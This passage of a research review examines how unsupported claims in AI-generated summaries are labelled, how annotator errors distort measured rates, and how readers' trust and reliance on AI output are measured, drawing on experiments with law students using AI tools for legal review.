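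Labelling each sentence separately did not remove the problem. In TofuEval, a dataset with expert labels for 4,903 summary sentences, all five models flagged an unsupported part in 13.9% of the sentences that the experts had passed. Zhang and colleagues reviewed ten of these and confirmed four. One sentence gave a resolution's number as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, and another said a city would provide land for housing when the source reported only a recommendation. A lawyer would want to catch both errors, which is a good argument for labelling each claim separately.

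### Claims that need outside knowledge

Even a checker who takes one claim at a time has to decide how much outside knowledge to use. In 2024 Bao and colleagues tried to address this with the "benign" label described earlier and a "questionable" label for cases people might judge differently. Their 11 annotators included many specialists in hallucination. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 for the clearly consistent and clearly unwanted cases, but 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third option and benign additions counted as consistent.

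Those figures were calculated after annotators had discussed their labels and could change them. Before the discussion, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Agreement is easier to reach after hearing each other's reasons than when checking independently.

Ding and colleagues found that several of these labels depended on what the annotators knew. One summary mentioned the 2014 Man Booker Prize shortlist, and every annotator accepted it. The passage referred only to the prize's 46th year, so a reader would have to know or look up that this was 2014.

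They replaced "benign" with a stricter category, "Out-Dependent". It covers sentences that the source alone does not establish but that the source and outside knowledge together do. The annotator must also cite a reliable web page. One of their examples is a summary that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times, which a golf fan would accept without noticing that the article mentions only his green jackets.

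Two annotators applied this scheme to 2,044 sentences from summaries of general, non-legal texts. They labelled 74% as supported by the source, 15% as unfaithful and 9% as Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. Counting all of these as unsupported would raise GPT-5's rate of unsupported sentences from about 6% to 22%. The models that Ding and colleagues tested as detectors found few of the Out-Dependent sentences and mostly labelled them as supported.

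People also add content from outside the source when they summarize. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using FActScore and three similar claim-by claim methods. One of its datasets, SciNews, pairs research papers with summaries for the general public. With the paper as the only evidence, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models averaged 0.741. When the methods could also search the web, the human score rose to about the level seen on the other datasets.

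The likely explanation is that the human writers added accurate background to help lay readers. A source-only rule penalises such additions as heavily as inventions, because neither appears in the source. Models stayed closer to the papers and were penalised less.

The legal dataset, EurLexSum, showed no such penalty. Its human summaries of European Union legal acts scored 0.850 under the source-only rule, and the models averaged 0.787. This may not hold for judgments, because someone summarising a judgment may need to supply the name of the legislation, which is already in the source when summarising an act.

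Claim 3 of the deposit summary, that the court imposed the penalty under the Housing Act 2004, is a case of this kind. Many lawyers would welcome the reference to the Act. One of the German reviewers preferred a generated summary to the court's own because the generated one also cited the relevant provision, although the provision may have come from the judgment.

Under a source-only rule, claim 3 is unsupported. Under Ding and colleagues' scheme, a housing lawyer who assumes the tenancy was in England could cite section 214 and label the claim "Out-Dependent". A colleague who also knows the law might object that the judgment doesn't give the location of the tenancy and that Scotland has its own deposit rules. Without the location, the judgment and the Act together don't establish which law the court applied, so the colleague would label the claim "Fabricated".

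The source-only rule will therefore probably produce better agreement, but it puts a useful reference in the same group as an invented one. A sensible compromise is to label each claim against the source first, then record separately whether outside law supports it, with the authority, jurisdiction and date. Evaluators can then publish both rates. Summary writers can also help by separating added law from the court's reasoning, as in "The judgment does not name a statute; in England, section 214 of the Housing Act 2004 governs such penalties."

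Letting annotators record doubt would also help. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of general text, agreement (alpha) was 0.68 on claims where no annotator reported uncertainty and 0.38 on claims where at least one did.

### Letting a model point out possible errors first

Having several people relabel everything is expensive. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) instead reviewed only disputed cases. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for hallucinations in two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. A case was disputed if the two models' labels and the original human label did not all match. Two of the researchers then independently judged all 41 disputed cases from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval.

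These two adjudicators agreed with each other on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. When both models contradicted the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. The share of summaries with a hallucination rose from 51.9% to 56.2% on QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% on SummEval.

The new labels also changed the comparison between the two models:

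| Accuracy | QAGS-C, original labels | QAGS-C, new labels | SummEval, original labels | SummEval, new labels (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | 90.7% |

Gemini's lead on QAGS-C grew from under 2 points to 6, while GPT's lead on SummEval almost disappeared. Nothing about the models had changed.

The new labels may still be wrong, though, because the procedure favours the models. The adjudicators saw each model's verdict and reasons before deciding, and a well-written explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. If they still disagreed after discussion, a vote settled the case, and the two models had two of the five votes. The procedure also could not find errors that both models and the original annotators missed, because nobody reviewed the cases on which all three agreed. A fairer test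 would show half the adjudicators the disputed sentence without the models' reasons and compare their decisions with those of the other half.

### What label errors do to rates and rankings

Annotators' mistakes distort the measured rate of unsupported claims most when the true rate is low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. An annotator finds 15 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the 980 supported claims, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The annotator has flagged 35 claims in total, so the published rate is 3.5% when the true rate is 2%. In general, the published rate is *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*, where *b* is the true rate, *m* is the share of unsupported claims the annotator misses, and *f* is the share of supported claims the annotator wrongly flags.

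For a much worse system with a true rate of 20%, the same annotator would produce a published rate of about 17%. Because the annotator's errors overstate the better system's rate and understate the worse one's, a tenfold difference shrinks to less than fivefold.

An annotator's mistakes also distort the scores of detectors. In the first example, a perfect detector would flag exactly the 20 unsupported claims, but scored against this annotator's labels, it would have a precision of 75%, a recall of 43% and an F1 score of 55%. A detector that copied all the annotator's mistakes would score 100%. In the earlier example of two lawyers, scoring either against the other gives an F1 of 50%, so a detector that scored 50% against lawyer B's labels would match them as well as lawyer A does.

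Random label errors usually shrink the gap between two detectors' scores without reversing their ranking. The ranking becomes unreliable when one detector has the same biases as the annotators. Zhang and colleagues point out that when annotators give favorable labels to summaries that are mostly right, a lenient detector can outrank a strict one that finds more real errors.

The choice of annotator can matter as much as the choice of detector. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested LLM judges on claims from AI search answers. Its two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. On 101 claims labelled by one annotator, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 Flash each matched at least 94% of the labels. On 102 claims labelled mostly by the other annotator alone, no judge matched more than 90.2%. The two sets contained different claims, so some of the gap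 may be because the second set was harder. Either way, a detector that scores 94% against one annotator's labels is not necessarily better than one that scores 90% against another's.

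## How to measure whether trust follows errors

Once checkers have labelled the wrong claims in a summary, researchers can compare those labels with readers' trust. But studies use the word "trust" for at least three different things. It can mean an attitude reported in a survey, confidence that a particular claim is correct, or behaviour such as accepting a claim, editing it or opening the source. One reader can show trust by one measure and distrust by another. For example, a lawyer might say in a survey that she distrusts AI, feel 95% sure that the landlord never protected the deposit because the summary says so plainly, and still check the judgment because her firm requires it.

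### Attitudes and behaviour

Later work on *calibrated trust* often starts from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but doesn't determine it, since a worker may trust a machine and still lack the time to set it up.

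Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system too much and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators trusted their automated controllers too little and rejected them.

Lee and See add two finer distinctions. *Resolution* is how much trust rises and falls with a machine's ability. A lawyer whose trust has poor resolution would trust an excellent summariser barely more than a bad one. *Functional specificity* means trusting each function according to how well it works. For example, a lawyer might trust a tool's dates more than its account of the court's reasoning. Asking whether trust follows errors applies the same idea to single claims.

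Survey answers are a weak guide to what people do. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught only 18.7%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so the survey scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person may trust a system just because it tends to agree with them.

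### What 192 users reported

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. They define a hallucination as plausible but factually incorrect output, whether or not it matches a source document. Of the 187 participants who had used a language model, 68% reported encountering a hallucination.

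| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Effect of hallucinations on trust | Unchanged 49%, slightly lower 20%, much lower 31% |
| Checking the model's output | Always 38%, selectively 51%, never 11% |

Some participants who said they always checked also admitted to relying uncritically on AI summaries. They may not have considered that a summary could be wrong. Another participant lost trust after seeing the survey's example of a hallucination, and worried about all the texts ChatGPT had already summarised for them. The survey therefore changed some of the attitudes it was meant to record.

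Ryser and colleagues conclude that users calibrate their trust to the situation. Their evidence supports only the narrower finding that many people report checking more when a mistake would matter. Checking more when the stakes are high is sensible, but people can do it without any idea which claim in a summary is wrong.

The survey also could not count errors that participants never noticed. More than half of those who had encountered hallucinations recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and some said they checked when an answer seemed strange. Neither habit would help much with the deposit summary, because its error, "never protected", reads as smoothly as the correct wording would.

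### Two well-calibrated readers

Readers' confidence in individual claims is easier to compare with errors. Suppose a summary contains 100 claims, 8 of them wrong, and two readers estimate how likely each claim is to be correct. Reader A gives every claim 92%. Reader B gives 98% to 90 claims, of which 2 are wrong, and 40% to the other 10, of which 6 are wrong.

*Calibration error* compares stated confidence with the share of claims that are correct. The researcher groups the claims by confidence and calculates Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *N*) × |*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ|, where *N* is the total number of claims, *n*ₖ the number in group *k*, *c*ₖ their average confidence and *a*ₖ the share that are correct. Reader A has one group, with 92% confidence and 92% correct, so the error is zero. Reader B's error is 0.2 percentage points, because 97.8% of the first group and exactly 40% of the second are correct.

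Both readers are therefore well calibrated, but Reader A can't identify any of the errors, so good average calibration does not show that trust follows errors. If each had time to check ten claims, Reader B would check the ten doubtful ones and find six errors, while Reader A would have to choose at random and would find fewer than one on average.

*Discrimination* is how well a reader's confidence separates correct claims from wrong ones. The usual score is the AUC, which Dang used for detectors. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct claims a reader would accept against the share of wrong ones, as the confidence needed for acceptance changes. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Reader A gives every claim the same confidence, so the AUC is 0.5, the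 score for guessing.

For Reader B there are 92 × 8 = 736 pairs of a correct and a wrong claim. Reader B is more confident in the correct claim in 528 pairs and equally confident in both claims in 200. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (528 + 100) ÷ 736, or 0.85. How ties are counted matters when readers use only a few levels of confidence. Without credit for ties, Reader B would score 0.72 and Reader A would score zero.

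The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the confidence in a claim and *o* is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Reader A scores 0.074 and Reader B scores 0.044.

When every claim in a group has the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

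Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *N*)(*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *N*)(*a*ₖ − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first part is a penalty for poor calibration. The second, also called resolution, lowers the score when a reader sorts claims into groups that differ in accuracy. The third depends only on *a*, the overall share of correct claims, so it is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.074 for both readers. Reader A's calibration penalty and resolution are both zero, so A's score is 0.074. Reader B's calibration penalty is negligible and the resolution is 0.030, so B's score is 0.044.

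Even the Brier score can rank readers wrongly for this purpose. A hesitant Reader C, for example, might sort the claims exactly as Reader B does but give 70% to the 90 claims and 60% to the 10.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (percentage points) | 0 | 0.2 | 27 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Errors found by checking the ten least trusted claims | 0.8 on average | 6 | 6 |

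Reader C has the worst Brier score of the three but would find as many errors as Reader B. A study should therefore report calibration and discrimination separately.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models, reserving the word "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence. Its version of Reader A is a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time.

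Yona and colleagues also warn that a model with a decent AUC can still have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Similarly, Reader B finds six errors in the first ten checks, but the last two are among 90 claims that all look equally safe, and finding both would take about 61 more checks on average. Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the whole trade-off curve, which for summaries would show the share of errors found after each number of checks.

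### How well ordinary readers discriminate

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) applied these measures to people reading AI answers. Participants saw a multiple-choice or trivia question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long superseded by December 2026.

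The participants' AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The internal confidence therefore contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting wrong answers. This is worrying for legal summaries, which may look more reliable just because they are longer. But these readers mostly lacked expertise in the subjects and had no source document to consult, so a lawyer who can check the judgment could do much better.

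Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded, then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's calibration and discrimination improved, but their final answers on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader can't find the right one.

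### Accepting and rejecting AI advice

A count of the wrong claims a reader accepts does not show whether the AI caused the mistakes. To separate the AI's influence from the reader's own errors, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people decide alone, then see the advice, then decide again. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differed:

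- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person ended up right, out of all those in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person stayed right, out of all those in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

*Over-reliance* is giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and *under-reliance* is keeping a wrong answer when the AI offers the right one. A lawyer over-relies if she reads the deposit judgment, correctly notes that the landlord protected the deposit late, then changes her note to "never" after reading the summary. Schemmer and colleagues would not count a second lawyer who misread the judgment and wrote "never" from the start as over-relying, because he would have been wrong without the summary.

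Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments. Ten used the older method, which treats every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, and ten used the method of Schemmer and colleagues. Over-reliance rates from the two groups are not comparable.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9% without highlighting, 69.5% with it). Average trust in the AI was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it on a seven-point scale, so a survey of trust alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

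An overall rate of appropriate reliance, reported alone, can hide how often people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not make people better at catching errors. People correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

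The overall rate of correct decisions can hide differences in how well readers catch errors, especially when errors are rare. If eight of 100 claims are wrong, Reader A, who accepts them all, is right about 92. Reader B, who rejects six of the errors and four correct claims, is right about 94. That is only two percentage points higher, although Reader A caught none of the errors.

### What lawyers' duties require

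Courts and bar associations now ask lawyers to do something close to adjusting their trust to an AI tool's errors. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examined the rules and guidance on AI that apply in New York's courts and found three recurring duties, each with a counterpart in research on automation. Lawyers are expected to understand a tool's limits (calibration), verify its output in proportion to the task (functional specificity), and review a document before filing it (the decision to accept or override).

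Williams proposes measuring two rates for each tool and task: how often reviewers accept correct output and, more important in his view, how often they catch incorrect output. A lawyer also needs to know how often the tool fails at that task and how serious the failures are. The guidance calls for much of this evidence, including error rates, independent benchmarks and comparisons with existing practice. Williams argues that most of it doesn't exist, so institutions prescribe training, checklists and human review instead. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm already had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output.

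Bar guidance recommends that workplaces track, among other figures, the share of AI output that reviewers accept at first reading. Williams points out that a high share may mean that the tool is good or that the reviewers are lenient. The only way to tell which is to test whether reviewers accept output with known errors.

Williams goes too far when he argues that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents because each one is unique. He also asks for failure rates by task, which are statistics about many unique documents. Those rates can't show that a particular summary is accurate, but a lawyer can use them to see which kinds of claim usually deserve a second look.

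### A study that could settle the question

A convincing experiment would give practising lawyers realistic summaries with known errors and record how confident they are in each claim and how they act on it. Expertise matters because a housing lawyer may notice that "never protected" seems inconsistent with a minimum penalty, while a layperson has no reason to. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople or crowd workers, and about seven used a simulated AI.

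The summaries should contain several kinds of error, such as invented authorities, wrong dates, a party's argument reported as a finding, missing conditions and reversed holdings. Each faulty claim should have a correct version. Half the lawyers would read that the landlord protected the deposit 12 days late, and half that the landlord never protected it. If average confidence were the same in both groups, trust would not be following that error, and neither the topic nor the sentence length could explain the result.

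Omissions need a separate test because they leave no claim to rate. Researchers could ask how sure the lawyers are that the summary includes every order the court made, then see whether the answers differ when the order on costs is missing. Williams argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. This test would show how often lawyers notice one simply because they expected the missing order.

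Some of the lawyers should work from the judgment alone, without AI, as a comparison group. The method of Schemmer and colleagues instead requires an unaided first decision from each participant, which is awkward for summaries because a lawyer who has already read the judgment has less need of one. If 85% of the comparison group correctly answered that protection was late, and only 60% of those given the faulty summary did, the summary would have lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. This comparison measures only the net effect, so it can't show which lawyers the summary misled.

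Every lawyer in the experiment needs access to the source and a realistic time limit. Without the source, the experiment tests whether lawyers notice errors that look implausible, and many legal errors look plausible. With unlimited time, a careful lawyer could check every claim, so her trust in each would hardly matter. Researchers should record which passages the lawyers open, how long they spend and which errors remain in the finished work. Asking for confidence ratings may itself make people read more carefully, so one group should do the work without giving them.

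### Planted errors and high error rates

Researchers often plant errors because natural ones are scarce. If 2% of claims are wrong, a study needs about 5,000 claims to include 100 errors, and checking them at a minute each would take lawyers more than 80 hours. Planting errors takes less time, and researchers know which claims they made false, but the errors may not resemble a model's own. An edited sentence may clash with the rest of the summary, whereas a model may repeat its mistake throughout.

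A test can also mislead if its mix of errors differs from the mix in real summaries. Suppose lawyers catch 90% of invented cases and 20% of misstated holdings. They would catch 55% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each, but 27% in real summaries if misstated holdings were nine times as common there. Publishing the catch rate for each kind of error lets others recalculate the total for a different mix. Including some errors that models made on their own would show whether the planted ones were realistic.

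The error rate also affects how carefully people read. A lawyer who finds three mistakes on the first page will read the rest suspiciously, while one who has found none in 20 summaries may stop looking. The error rate can also change readers' scores when their behavior stays the same. If half the claims were wrong and Reader A still gave each a 92% chance of being correct, the calibration error would rise from zero to 42 points.

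Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Part of the overconfidence they found may therefore come from the choice of questions. The low AUC is stronger evidence because it compares one right answer with one wrong answer at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are.

Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews on which it was right only half the time. They use the term "appropriate reliance" only when people do better with the AI than either would alone. With highlighting, participants averaged 56.3%, compared with 53.9% for their own first answers and 50% for the AI, but the gain over their first answers was too small to count as an improvement. A rough calculation that treats human and AI errors as independent suggests that, if participants had behaved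 the same way with the AI at its usual accuracy, they would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with 86% if they had accepted every verdict.

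## Experiments with lawyers and law students

No experiment published by December 2026 appears to have had practising lawyers rate their confidence in each claim of a summary with known errors. The closest studies mostly used law students, and they measured trust in different ways or not at all.

### One-sentence summaries of complaints

For *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues ran an experiment in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They gave 206 students from nine US law schools three complaints, the documents in which plaintiffs set out their allegations at the start of a lawsuit. The students answered 20 multiple-choice questions about them, such as where a company was licensed to do business, and gave an opinion on the strength of each case. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One had no AI help, one saw a one-sentence AI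 summary of each complaint, one saw AI highlighting in the complaint's text, and one had both. All the students could read the full complaints, with no time limit.

The highlighting was based on the weight the model gave each word of the complaint as it wrote the summary, with darker shading for the words that influenced the summary most. Students with highlighting alone finished in just under 16 minutes on average, 30% faster than students without AI, who took 22 minutes. Every group answered between 85% and 88% of the questions correctly, so working faster did not measurably reduce accuracy.

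The summaries alone improved neither speed nor accuracy. The choice of questions probably explains much of this, because most of them concerned details that could not fit in a one-sentence summary. The first summary contained the answer to only one of the six questions about its complaint, so students who had it still needed to read the complaint. The result is weak evidence about the page-long summaries that lawyers now get from language models.

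The summaries that Nielsen and colleagues used were also better than the tool's average. Thomson Reuters, which employed two of the four researchers, supplied 100 complaints with their summaries, and two attorneys judged whether each summary was ready to publish. Both approved 58 of the summaries, and only one approved another 33. The researchers chose their three complaints from the 58.

Even these three summaries would fail a strict check for faithfulness. The first begins "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race", which the plaintiff alleged but no court had found. The other two also state accusations as facts. A subscriber who knows that the sentence summarises a complaint will understand it as an allegation, which may be why both attorneys approved it, but someone who reads it in a case file might not.

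Nielsen and colleagues asked students how well they thought they had performed, but not whether they trusted the summaries. They added the question partway through, and 68 students answered it. The average rating ranged from 3.5 out of 5 without AI to 4.1 with both kinds of help, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Students who rated themselves higher tended to be more accurate. These ratings measure students' confidence in their own work as a whole, so they can't show whether anyone doubted a particular statement by the AI.

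The third complaint offers a rough, unplanned test of whether students relied on the summary. According to the summary, a debt collector gave the plaintiff "false and misleading information". One question asked which of the collector's actions counted as an unfair practice. The right answer was that it had tried to collect a debt it did not own, and one wrong option was that it had used false representations to obtain information about a consumer. Students who relied on the summary should have been more likely to pick that wrong option, but the groups' answers to this question did not differ detectably. With only about 50 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

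Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same tool that did examine trust. Two attorneys whose job was to review the summaries took 148 seconds per complaint without highlighting and 83 seconds with it. In interviews, they said they trusted the summaries more with highlighting. Nobody scored the accuracy of their reviews, so they may have worked faster because the highlighting led them straight to the relevant passages, or because they had become less careful.

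In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) gave criminal justice undergraduates either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it, then asked both groups the same questions. Students with the summary could not answer correctly or fully because it left out much of the depth of the case. This is direct evidence of harm from omissions, although the students were not training as lawyers. The study leaves open whether they knew that something was missing, which matters because a reader who knows can go back to the judgment instead of writing down a wrong answer.

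### Recommendations with quoted evidence

The most informative trial tested a tool for reviewing default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year in debt cases, and its staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy unpaid debts. Of these cases, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum awarded, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment.

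Their tool, the Default Assistant, checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment. For each part of a requirement, a search selects either four or ten pages from the case file, which averages about 55 pages. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, copies the relevant quotations and tables from those pages. Ordinary software then looks for each one in the file, replaces the model's copy with the original wording, and discards anything it can't find. GPT-4.1 receives only what remains and writes a verdict of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites this evidence. The reviewer sees the quotations under the verdict and can open the pages they came from.

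This design prevents invented quotations, but the assistant can still reach a wrong verdict from a real one. Suppose the complaint dates the last payment to 4 December 2022, but an account statement in the file dates it to 2018. If the search missed the statement, the assistant would quote the complaint accurately and wrongly conclude that the company had sued in time. A reviewer who only checked the quotation against the complaint would miss the error.

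Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes, and assigned them at random to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Three research assistants had already labelled every case independently, and the majority label counted as correct.

With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and the time spent on it fell by 25.9%. Each group's results cover 204 case reviews, or 1,428 decisions on single requirements. The published accuracy, precision and recall for each requirement imply these totals:

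| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Defects missed | 22 | 14 |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected | 145 | 77 |
| All errors | 167 | 91 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students without the assistant tended to reject, and about two-thirds of their rejections were wrong. Missed defects matter more to a debtor, and these fell by only eight. Six of the eight concerned one requirement, that the company must not ask for more than it had claimed in its complaint. On the debtor's address, students with the assistant found one fewer defect than those without it. There were so few defects that a difference of one or two on any requirement could easily be due to chance.

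### When the students overrode the assistant

The same figures imply that 106 of the assistant's 1,428 verdicts, or about 7%, were wrong. Students who accepted every verdict would therefore have made 106 errors. The students with the assistant made 91, a small net gain, because they often overrode it both when it was wrong and when it was right.

Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's 106 mistakes, which means at least 54. They therefore accepted at most 52 wrong verdicts, so at least 39 of their own 91 errors must have come from rejecting correct verdicts. If they caught more than 54 mistakes, they must also have rejected more correct verdicts, because the total of 91 is fixed. Between 54% and 58% of their rejections were right.

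Little more than half of the students' overrides were right, but since only 7% of the verdicts were wrong, random overrides would have been right 7% of the time. The students rejected more than half of the wrong verdicts and no more than 7% of the correct ones. Of the experiments with legal readers described here, this one gives the clearest sign that readers can be less likely to accept AI output when it is wrong.

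The students may not have sensed which verdicts were doubtful, though. They had the file and a checklist, so some may have done the review themselves and compared answers. Unaided students did somewhat better than aided ones on the items the assistant got wrong, so seeing a wrong verdict seems to have led some students to accept a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. This is over-reliance as defined earlier, except that the comparison is between two groups rather than between one person's first and second answers. The effect appeared across the requirements but involved only a few cases in each, and the gains from following correct verdicts were much larger.

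The students also rated their confidence in each decision from 0 to 100, the closest any of these studies came to claim-by-claim ratings. Based on the published percentages, average confidence was roughly 73 without the assistant and 75 with it, and the 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant. If the ratings are read as probabilities, both groups were underconfident, since they were right about 88% and 94% of the time, respectively. Steyvers and colleagues found that lay readers of AI answers, who had no source to consult, were overconfident.

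These averages can't show whether the students felt less sure when the assistant was wrong. Worledge and colleagues published only the averages, but they have both the ratings and the correct labels, so they could calculate the AUC described in the previous section, separately for right and wrong verdicts.

The trial also had no group that saw the verdicts without the quotations, so it can't show that the quotations helped students catch mistakes. Earlier research suggests that they might, because explanations that let people check an answer tend to reduce over-reliance, while those that only describe the AI's reasoning can increase it. In addition, at 12 cases each, 204 reviews would come from only 17 people, but 66 participants split into two groups should give about 33 in each. Worledge and colleagues don't explain the difference.

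The labels are imperfect too. On the five requirements where the annotators found any defects, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. Annotators disagreed about the date of the last payment in 12% of cases, and students using the assistant also got it wrong in 12%. Taking the majority of three labels reduces the problem, but some of the students' apparent errors may still be errors in the labels.

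Conditions in court would also be harder. Unaided students spent nearly six minutes on an average case, 50% more time than court staff have, while those with the assistant took a little over four. The checklist probably helped both groups, and the court's own procedure does not use one. Staff who handle hundreds of cases might use the assistant better than novices, or they might stop opening the quotations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

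The assistant's answers about a debt case were also much easier to check than a summary would be, because it answered fixed yes-or-no questions and gave evidence for each answer. A free-form summary of a deposition might contain 40 claims that nobody had listed in advance, with no separate verdict on any of them. A reader would have to decide which claims to question before opening the source.

### Errors left in finished work

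Other trials have examined the work law students produce with AI. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. A follow-up, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), tested two newer kinds of tool, both from 2024: Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval-augmented generation, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

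In an October 2024 experiment, 127 students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan each completed six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as a memo, a client email and an analysis of a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. Graders did not know which tool, if any, had been used. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, both tools raised overall quality on four of the six assignments. Neither consistently improved accuracy, and Vincent AI reduced it on one assignment.

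The graders also counted hallucinations, which Law360 describes as made-up facts:

| Work done with | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Vincent AI | 3 |
| No AI | 4 |
| o1-preview | 11 |

Each total comes from about 254 pieces of work, so hallucinations were rare in every condition. The difference between 3 and 4 is meaningless, and the gap between 4 and 11 is only weak evidence of a real difference. If hallucinations occurred independently and at the same underlying rate in two conditions, a split at least that uneven would appear about 12% of the time. The counts are consistent with retrieval reducing hallucinations, but they are too small to establish that it does.

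These totals count the hallucinations left in the students' finished work, including any the students introduced, so they measure the tools' accuracy only indirectly. Three hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI could mean that the tool made three and the students missed them all, or that it made 50 and they caught 47. Recording what each tool wrote before the student edited it would show which happened.

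The students' opinions of the tools did not match the results very well. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated o1-preview better for speed and Vincent AI better for quality, although o1-preview had produced the larger gains in quality. Perhaps they gave Vincent AI credit for its links to legal sources, which would mean that their trust followed a visible feature more closely than it followed the marks. The questionnaire did not test that explanation.

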